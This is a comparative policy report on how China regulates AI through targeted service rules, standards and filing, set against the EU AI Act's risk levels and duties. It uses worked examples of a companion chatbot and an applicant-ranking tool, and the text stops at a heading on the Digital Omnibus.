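# China's pilots and standards compared with the EU AI Act as ways to regulate AI

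## The two regulatory systems and the terms used to compare them

China and the European Union (EU) both have binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The EU has one statute, the AI Act, which covers nearly all uses of AI. China has no such statute, and its regulators instead write separate rules for particular AI services, leave much of the detail to technical standards, and test some policies in selected places or firms before extending them nationwide.

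The contrast matters most to governments that have not yet legislated, because they must decide early in drafting whether to write one law for AI as a whole or several rules for particular kinds of it. China and the EU are the obvious places to look for experience, but both systems are changing. In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the AI Act that covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain sensitive uses or in regulated products. In November 2026 an official of China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

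### Comprehensive laws and targeted rules

*Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023), a comparison for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes a "horizontal" from a "vertical" approach. In the horizontal approach, regulators write one regulation for the many effects AI can have, while in the vertical approach they write different regulations for different applications or types of AI. The AI Act is a horizontal regulation, or comprehensive law, which sets rules for AI across sectors and uses. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media ("deep synthesis" in the Chinese texts) and generative AI are vertical regulations, or targeted rules, each of which binds one kind of AI service or addresses one kind of harm.

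A comprehensive law gives firms a fixed set of requirements to plan around and covers uses of AI that an overstretched sector regulator might never address. But it becomes outdated unless the legislature can amend it. It also has to stay vague, because no single text can give exact requirements for every use, so a standards body, sector regulator or court must supply the details. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worried that industry might dominate the standards bodies and set weak requirements. Targeted rules can address a known harm directly, and regulators can reuse what worked when they write the next rule. Without coordination between agencies, however, these rules become a patchwork that is expensive to comply with. On this view, the better choice for a country depends on how readily its legislature acts and how well its agencies work together.

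That argument dates from February 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, and some of it can now be checked against events. The EU has since shown that it can amend the law. Its standards have also caused trouble, though so far mainly by being late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, EU legislators attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. These delays differ from the problem the Carnegie comparison described, but they have the same cause, which is that the law depends on other bodies for its detail.

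O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought China's targeted rules might serve as building blocks for a broader regime, as earlier internet rules had for the country's Cybersecurity Law. The planning commission's recent statements are consistent with that view. In July 2026, it promised to speed up work on an AI law, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and it did so again in November, when China still had no national AI statute.

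Neither system is purely of one type. China has three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, that apply to AI in any service. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), a survey from a professional association for privacy specialists, gives examples: a developer needs people's consent before training a model on their personal data, and a firm that uses AI to make decisions must carry out impact assessments. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a general provision on AI, the first in any Chinese national law. Several of China's targeted rules also share a requirement called filing, in which a company submits its algorithm or generative AI service to the internet regulator.

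The AI Act departs from the pure type in the other direction. Most of it sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, but a separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Council and the Parliament added it, and it grades models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The reason is that classifying AI by use works poorly for a model that can serve almost any use. In 2026 the European Union departed further from the single-law plan when it moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and into machinery law, which the legislators called "a sectoral approach".

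Both systems therefore have general and specific rules. They differ more sharply in the legal rank of the instruments that contain their AI-specific duties.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking of Chinese legal instruments. It has semi-constitutional status, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) makes and the premier signs, rank below laws. Departmental rules, which ministries and other central agencies make, rank below administrative regulations and often have "measures" or "provisions" in their titles.

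Most of China's AI rules are at the bottom of this order. Seven departments jointly issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, a departmental rule in force since August 2023. The law firm DLA Piper's survey *AI Laws of the World* (2025) lists no AI-specific regulation from the State Council and only the new provision in the Cybersecurity Law from the legislature.

Because departmental rules rank low, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. If a departmental rule contradicts a law, the law prevails. Departmental rules have equal authority among themselves, so if two of them conflict and neither clearly applies, the State Council has to settle the matter. It can also change or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. Given these limits, the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity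 Law matters because it gives agencies a statute to cite when they write further AI rules. DLA Piper reads it as potentially opening the way for such rules.

The Legislation Law also lets the legislature authorise the State Council to regulate first on some matters that would otherwise need a law. Once the regulation has been tested in practice and conditions are ripe for a law, the State Council must ask the legislature to enact one. Provinces may likewise regulate many matters that no national law or regulation yet covers, but any provision that contradicts a later national one loses its force.

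Technical standards and policy documents fall outside this ranking, though companies have to keep track of both. Some standards are mandatory, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as the departmental measures it implements. Others are only recommended, such as a 2025 standard on the security of generative AI services. Counts of China's AI standards vary widely. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* put the number at more than 50 in early 2026, while China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported nearly 200 key standards in August.

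A policy document sets a direction for officials but creates no duty that a regulator could enforce against a firm. The main current example is the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets of 70% AI penetration in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

### The ranks of EU rules

The EU governs AI mainly through regulations, which are laws that apply directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation, and the Parliament and the Council pass it. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus are both regulations, which is why the Omnibus could change the Act.

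A delegated act ranks below a regulation. The Commission adopts it under a power that the regulation grants, and may use it only to supplement or amend the regulation's non-essential elements. For instance, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying which AI Act requirements may be limited for certain products because product-safety law already protects people equally well.

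Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law. Firms can use them to plan, but the guidelines create no new obligations. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI.

A code of practice is a voluntary document that describes how companies can meet their duties. The code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025 with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and it covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance, but EU legislators have described its legal effect as "limited" because it carries no presumption of conformity.

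Only harmonised standards, and the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, carry the full presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission may adopt common specifications, which have the same effect, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is on its way. Although harmonised standards are voluntary and come from bodies outside the EU institutions, they give companies more legal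 safety than the Commission's own guidelines.

The EU has put its AI duties higher in its legal hierarchy than China has, close to the top, which gives them legal authority but makes them hard to change. When the standards ran late, the Commission needed the Parliament and the Council to pass another regulation to move the dates for high-risk systems. A Chinese agency can change its own departmental rule without the legislature.

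### The main bodies

China has not appointed a single regulator for AI, but one agency leads:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues most of the binding AI rules, often jointly with other departments, and receives the filings.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-issues some of those rules, including the labelling measures, and has set up a technical committee for AI standards in industry.
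- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of the standards on AI safety.

In the EU the work falls to one central office and many national ones:

- The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, together with AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions.
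- National market surveillance authorities, which each member state designates, supervise most other AI systems and the organisations that use them.

China has many AI rules but one dominant agency, while the EU has one AI law but separate authorities in each member state. Much of the consistency expected from a comprehensive law therefore depends on whether those authorities interpret it the same way. Before the law passed, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan raised the risk that they would not.

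### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the hardest test for either system. The AI Act's category of general-purpose model is much wider and includes older and weaker large language models. The frontier changes with each major release, so a model can drop out of it without being altered.

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from frontier AI, such as help with making weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. A discriminatory hiring tool or an unlabeled deepfake can also do damage, but neither needs a frontier model, and the damage usually stays within one kind of use. Frontier risk is harder to tie to a particular use, because the same model might help one person write software and another attack a power grid. China tends to regulate by service and the EU by use, and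 both approaches were designed for harms that are easier to tie to a particular service or use.

### Outline of events, 2021 to December 2026

The Chinese dates below come mainly from DLA Piper, IAPP and the University of Turku. The EU dates come from the European Parliament's timeline, the Official Journal, European Sources Online and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

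| Year | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No AI-specific rule yet in force | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2022 | 1 March: recommendation algorithm rules take effect | 6 December: Council adopts its position |
| 2023 | 10 January: deep synthesis rules take effect<br>15 August: generative AI measures take effect | 14 June: Parliament adopts its position<br>9 December: Parliament and Council reach informal agreement |
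| 2024 | TC260 publishes security requirements for generative AI services | 13 June: Parliament and Council sign the AI Act<br>1 August: AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | 1 September: labelling measures and mandatory labelling standard take effect<br>28 October: legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law<br>27 December: CAC publishes draft rules on human-like AI services | 2 February: first prohibitions apply<br>10 July: code of practice for general-purpose models appears<br>2 August: duties for general-purpose models apply<br>19 November: Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
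| 2026 | 1 January: amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect<br>April: ten departments issue a trial guideline on AI ethics review<br>31 July and 3 November: planning commission promises faster work on an AI law | 27 July: Digital Omnibus enters into force<br>2 August: most remaining rules apply, except those for high-risk systems<br>October: first European standard for the AI Act appears<br>2 December: prohibitions added by the Omnibus apply |

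## China's separate rules for particular AI services

China's targeted rules started with recommendation feeds in 2022 and moved on to synthetic media, chatbots and, in 2026, AI companions. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey for lawyers, calls this piece-by-piece method a "small-incision" approach. The CAC led work on all four main service rules.

### What the four rules cover

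The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use algorithms to send online information to users in China. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide to the Chinese rules, lists five types of algorithm, which generate content, personalise a feed, rank items, filter search results, or make dispatching and scheduling decisions. Companies must let users switch personalisation off, explain the basic logic of their recommendations, and offer a mode for minors that limits content and time. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

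These companies must also file the algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment if their services have "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilisation", which roughly means that opinions can spread or people can organise through them. The two rules of 2023 use the same test.

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover synthetic text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Regulators were worried about disinformation and impersonation. A provider must verify users' real names and put a visible notice on output that could mislead, such as a swapped face or an imitated voice. If its tool edits faces or voices, the provider must also obtain separate consent for that. The provisions also bind the "technical supporter", the company that supplies the service's underlying model or algorithm.

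Since August 2023, the Interim Measures on generative AI have covered any service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, handle complaints, and prevent discrimination. Providers that find unlawful output must deal with it promptly and then train the model further to prevent a recurrence. A service with "public opinion properties" also needs a security assessment and a filing.

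The newest of the four rules concerns companion services. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the authorities saw risks in these products that the earlier rules did not fully address, including emotional dependency and psychological harm.

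The December 2025 draft was broader. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it would have covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts. The final text excludes customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. It also replaces the human takeover with a duty to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text is stricter about minors, for whom it completely bans virtual partners and virtual family members.

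Article 20, the AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. It sets no detailed duties for companies, so they still have to read the service rules to learn what they must do.

### Offering a service to the public

For generative AI, the duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. Article 2 of the generative AI measures (2023) exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The companion rule also covers only services to the public. The two older rules have a similar effect because they apply to "internet information services". Article 2 of the deep synthesis provisions (2022), for example, covers the use of deep synthesis to provide such a service.

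This suits a regulator whose main business is what people see online. It also leaves out a good deal:

- A bank that builds a chatbot for its own staff has no duties under the generative AI measures, however many staff use it.
- A laboratory can train and test a model without filing, and a frontier model that stays inside the company remains outside the measures.
- A product meant only for users abroad probably falls outside too. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* read the draft companion rule that way, and the final version keeps the same limit to the public in China.

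The measures are less clear about sales between businesses. They count a company as a provider even if it only offers access through a programming interface, or API (Han Kun note on filing, 2023). But Article 2 does not define "the public", so a tool sold to a few hundred corporate customers could arguably fall inside or outside the measures.

The generative AI measures apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed the filing procedure, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The companion rule has no such clause on foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks it is unlikely to apply to offshore companies.

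### How filing works

"Filing" covers two procedures that companies often confuse. Algorithm filing comes from the 2022 rule and concerns an algorithm's purpose and operation. Generative AI filing concerns a model and the service built on it, and is more demanding. There is also a lighter procedure, registration, for an application that calls on a model someone else has already filed. A generative AI service with public opinion properties goes through these steps:

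1. The company works out whether it needs a filing or a registration. Using a filed model through an API calls only for registration. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes a full filing much more likely, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that serves foreign companies.
2. It carries out a security assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 document from the standards committee TC260, tells providers which tests to run and to hand in the report.
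3. It submits the assessment with an application form and supporting material. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, lists a set of blocked keywords, the test questions, a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the rules that staff followed when labelling training data.
4. The provincial office of the internet regulator reviews the file and passes it up to the national CAC. A registration ends at the local level.
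5. The CAC gives the service a number and publishes it. The company must then show the model's name and its filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

Algorithm filing needs fewer documents. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists four: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment, and the text the regulator will publish. According to the guide's summary, any company that uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information to users has to file, but Article 24 of the 2022 provisions limits the duty to services with public opinion properties.

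Filing was at first closer to notification. Article 24 gives a company ten working days after it starts a service to submit its details, from which ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* infers that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch, not a licence before it. For generative AI, filing and any required security assessment now come before launch, according to The Legal 500. Because two levels of government also examine the application, the procedure works much like a licence.

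Estimates of how long filing takes come from parties with an interest in the answer. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that sells to companies that find the process daunting, estimates three to six months for a generative AI filing. Beijing has more practice than any other city and a reason to advertise its speed, so two to six months seems a fair expectation.

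By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, the number of filed services rose by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled, which suggests that more companies are building on other firms' models. Beijing accounts for about a quarter of the filings, with 325 by late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

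These figures count only services that passed review. The notices do not include the number of applications that regulators rejected or companies abandoned, so the figures cannot show how strict the review is.

### How later rules reuse earlier ones

None of the later rules repeals an earlier one. Each adds duties for a new product and reuses existing procedures, which is partly why the individual texts can stay short.

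| Component | Early version | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation rule, 2022 | Deep synthesis rule (Article 19), generative AI measures (Article 17), companion rule (Article 26) |
| Security assessment | Recommendation rule, 2022 | All three later rules, with new triggers for companions |
| Special mode for minors | Recommendation rule, 2022 | Companion rule, with parental controls and settings for different ages |
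| Notice that content is synthetic | Deep synthesis rule, 2023 | Labelling measures of 2025, which the companion rule takes up |
| Training data duties | Deep synthesis rule and generative AI measures, 2023 | Companion rule, with a check on synthetic training data |

Sharing an online filing system has helped settle some overlaps between the rules. The 2022 rule already mentioned algorithms that generate content, so when the deep synthesis rule was introduced, it was unclear whether deep synthesis was a different category. The filing system combined the two into a single option, which in Han Kun's view settled the question in practice.

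This method leaves each company to work out which combination of rules applies to its service. A companion app must follow the companion rule and any of the three earlier rules that apply. Latham & Watkins advises providers that already comply with those three to identify what more they need to do, particularly on minors, older users, dependency and training data.

### Political content and user safety

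The rules serve two aims, and another country might want to copy only one of them. The first is to control political content. Article 4 of the generative AI measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same clause bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information, some of which many democracies also restrict. The companion rule has a similar list and adds "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version.

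The second aim is user safety, and the companion rule goes much further on this than its predecessors. Article 8 contains six prohibitions (City-Yuwa law firm's Japanese translation, 2026). Four protect users' health or judgement by barring services from encouraging self-harm, generating content that could harm minors, fostering emotional dependency, or manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. A fifth forbids coaxing private information or state secrets out of users. Only the remaining one is mainly about politics and public morals.

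Some duties belong to neither group. Article 4 of the generative AI measures also requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health. This protects people a system generates content about, whether or not they use it.

The political aim also shapes which services get the closest scrutiny. Under the first three rules, filing and security assessment depend on whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This test was not obviously designed for services that could badly hurt individual users without affecting public debate. Under the companion rule, a provider must also submit an assessment when it launches the service, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment has to cover how the provider recognises users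 in crisis, how long people spend on the service, and how old they are. This changes what the regulator asks about, though so far only for one kind of product.

### A companion chatbot under the Chinese rules

A start-up, for example, might plan an app in which users talk to fictional characters, some of them romantic partners. It would offer the app to the public in China and use a large language model that another company has already filed.

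The companion rule applies because the characters imitate people and the relationship is meant to continue. The generative AI measures also apply, and so does the deep synthesis rule if, for instance, the characters speak in synthetic voices. The 2022 rule would apply too if a feed suggested new characters based on a user's past chats. Since the start-up calls a filed model through an API, it can probably register instead of filing, but it will probably need a full filing if it retrains the model to make its characters more convincing. Before launch, it must also send a security assessment to the provincial office, and app stores have to check its assessment and filing status before listing the app.

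The start-up must also change the product's design. Users must give their age and, where needed, the details of a guardian or emergency contact. The start-up has to identify minors and block their access to the romantic characters, and it needs a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other character. It must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the character may not prolong the conversation. The start-up may not use chats that contain sensitive personal information as training data without the user's separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

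If a user clearly shows suicidal intent, the company must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Once the app is running, the provincial office reviews the assessment report every year and can inspect the company on site.

This list covers nearly all the harms that people associate with companion apps, and the main doubts are about its exact scope. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rule for defining terms loosely, leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear, and classifying vulnerable users too crudely. They would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers and also take a user's mental condition into account. Both proposals matter for the start-up, because it depends on a model it did not build, and a lonely 40-year-old may be at more risk from its product than a cheerful 17-year-old.

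Early signs suggest that the rule is affecting the market, but they are hard to interpret. A Xinhua commentary, republished as Zhejiang Online's *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), noted that some platforms had withdrawn AI agent features around the time the rule took effect and treated this as proof that compliance was becoming the norm. The withdrawals may equally mean that some companies found the features not worth the trouble. In September and October, the CAC recorded one companion service among 133 new filings, but companion apps built on another company's model would appear among the registrations instead, and the CAC's notice does not break those down by type.

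### A tool that ranks job applicants

A company might sell employers software that reads applications, scores each candidate and gives the personnel department a ranked list. Applicants never see the software.

The 2022 rule mentions ranking algorithms, but it regulates companies that push online information to users, not employers sorting their own applications. It better fits a recruitment website that ranks vacancies for job-seekers, which would have to offer the opt-out and explain its recommendations. The deep synthesis rule covers synthetic media, and the companion rule excludes work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction.

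The generative AI measures come closest to covering the hiring tool. If the tool uses a large language model to write an assessment of each candidate, it generates text, and the measures ban discrimination, including by sex, age and health. But Article 2 exempts the employer, because it uses the tool internally and doesn't offer it to the public. The vendor's position depends on whether its corporate customers count as the public. Even if they do, filing applies only to services with public opinion properties, which a hiring tool hardly has. The discrimination ban, which would help a rejected applicant most, therefore probably does not apply.

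Two other sources of law do apply to the tool. The Personal Information Protection Law requires an impact assessment and requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. When a decision significantly affects someone, Article 24 lets that person ask for an explanation and refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone. These rights are substantial, but an applicant can use them only after learning that software was involved, and they provide little guidance on how a vendor should test its product.

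The trial measures on AI ethics review, issued in 2026, apply to companies' AI work whether or not it leads to a public service. Reviewers check, among other things, whether an algorithm's design guards against bias. For most projects, the reviewer is the company's own ethics committee. Outside experts have to review only three categories, and hiring is not one of them. The categories are systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake.

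So no AI-specific rule requires anyone outside the company to test the hiring tool for accuracy or bias before an employer uses it, and no public register would list it. None of the four service rules divides responsibility between the vendor that built the tool and the employer that relies on it. These gaps exist because the service rules mostly protect users and the public sphere, and a job applicant is neither the tool's user nor its audience. The same would be true of a tenant turned down by a landlord's software.

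Legal scholars at Nanjing University published a proposal for a basic AI law in April 2026 that would class AI used in employment as high-risk and give rights to the people it affects, as AI Safety in China reported. The proposal has no legal force. Under the present system, hiring software will get its own safeguards only if a government department writes a rule for it.

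## The EU AI Act as one law for all uses of AI

The AI Act sorts most AI systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment software, for which China has no specific AI rule. The Act gives separate duties to the software's vendor, which it calls the provider, and to the employer, which it calls the deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

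The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer, whereas China's generative AI measures exempt internal use. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, and private use by individuals. It also excludes development work before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

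### The four levels of regulation

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way |
| High-risk systems | Recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, AI in medical devices | Full set of duties for provider and deployer |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, synthetic media, emotion recognition | People must learn that AI is involved |
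| All other uses | Fraud detection by banks | No specific duties |

A system can fall under more than one level, so a high-risk chatbot must also meet the transparency duties. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, outside these levels.

The Act originally prohibited eight practices, and several of the bans are narrower than their usual names suggest. "Social scoring" is illegal only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a grave and imminent threat, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must also allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.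 Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

The transparency duties fall on both providers and deployers. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

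For all other uses, the Act adds only a general duty to support AI literacy among staff, though data protection and consumer law still apply. Closely related products can be treated differently. A system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud is not.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The annotated copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*, shows when each part takes effect.

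The product route covers AI that is itself a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. The product must also need an outside conformity assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. In a hospital device, software that detects a dangerous fault would count as a safety component, but software that remembers each nurse's screen settings would not.

The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

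- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Commission can add or change uses within these areas by delegated act if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would take a new law.

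A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's assessment.
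- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as people's work performance, reliability or behaviour.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before sale and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the written reasons. A mistaken or self-serving classification could therefore stand until an authority happens to check it.

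### The provider's duties

The provider of a high-risk system has eight main tasks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording.

1. It runs a risk management process for as long as the system exists. It identifies foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduces them through design where possible, then through controls and information. Before sale it tests the system against measures and thresholds that it set in advance.
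2. It governs its data. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must check them for bias. Under strict conditions it may process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct that bias.
3. It writes technical documentation before sale and keeps it for ten years. This covers design choices, training data, test results and accuracy for particular groups of people. The system must also log events automatically, and deployers must receive instructions for use.
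4. It designs the system for human oversight. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design should also help that person resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
5. It achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and states the level of accuracy in the instructions.
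6. It completes a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity. A substantial modification calls for a new assessment.
7. It registers itself and the system in an EU database if the use is listed in Annex III. Entries on policing and migration go into a non-public part, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.
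8. It monitors the system after sale. It reviews experience from actual use, corrects or recalls a system that breaks the rules, and reports serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave the real thresholds to technical standards, most of which are late.

In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality management, documentation and design process. In biometrics it can do the same if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act. Until it does,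 a Chinese chatbot with "public opinion properties" gets more official scrutiny before launch than a European system that helps decide who receives welfare benefits.

### The deployer's duties

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also keep the logs for at least six months and watch for problems. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

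Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system with a listed use makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

Some deployers must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers do not have to make the assessment.

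A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants could become a provider. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

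### A companion chatbot under the AI Act

The start-up with the companion app would have much less to do in the EU than in China. Companionship is not among the eight areas, and such an app is not normally a regulated product, so it is usually not high-risk.

Under the Act, an app that infers sadness from a user's face is an emotion recognition system and therefore high-risk. An app that infers sadness from typed messages could foster the same dependency, but it is not high-risk on this ground because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data.

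If the start-up doesn't use emotion recognition, it mainly has to meet the transparency duties. It must make clear that the characters are AI and put machine-readable marks on their messages, voices and pictures.

Two of the prohibitions could also apply. The Act bans using manipulative or deceptive techniques and exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A character that pleads with users to stay online is therefore not illegal in itself. In China, a character may not prolong the conversation once a user asks to leave, whether or not harm follows.

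Unlike China's rules, the Act also does not require the start-up to send officials a security assessment before launch, keep minors away from romantic characters, remind users of the time every two hours, or contact someone when a user is suicidal. The Commission cannot add a ninth area to Annex III, so adding these duties to the Act would take an amendment.

### A tool that ranks job applicants under the AI Act

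The hiring tool is covered by Annex III, which includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The vendor cannot use the exemption, because scoring applicants means profiling them. A program that only converts applications into a common format might qualify, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

The vendor would therefore have to carry out all eight tasks. For example, it would check whether its training data reflect an employer's past preference for men, correct any bias, and record what it did. The employer would need a trained person with the authority to overrule the ranking. It would also have to tell applicants about the system so that they could challenge a decision.

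Neither China nor the EU requires anyone outside the vendor to test a hiring tool before sale. The AI Act still helps job applicants more, because it requires the vendor to test the tool, document the results and show them to an authority on request, and it also places duties on the employer.

The Act's duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, so until then a rejected applicant in the EU has little more AI-specific protection than one in China.

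### The Digital Omnibus on AI

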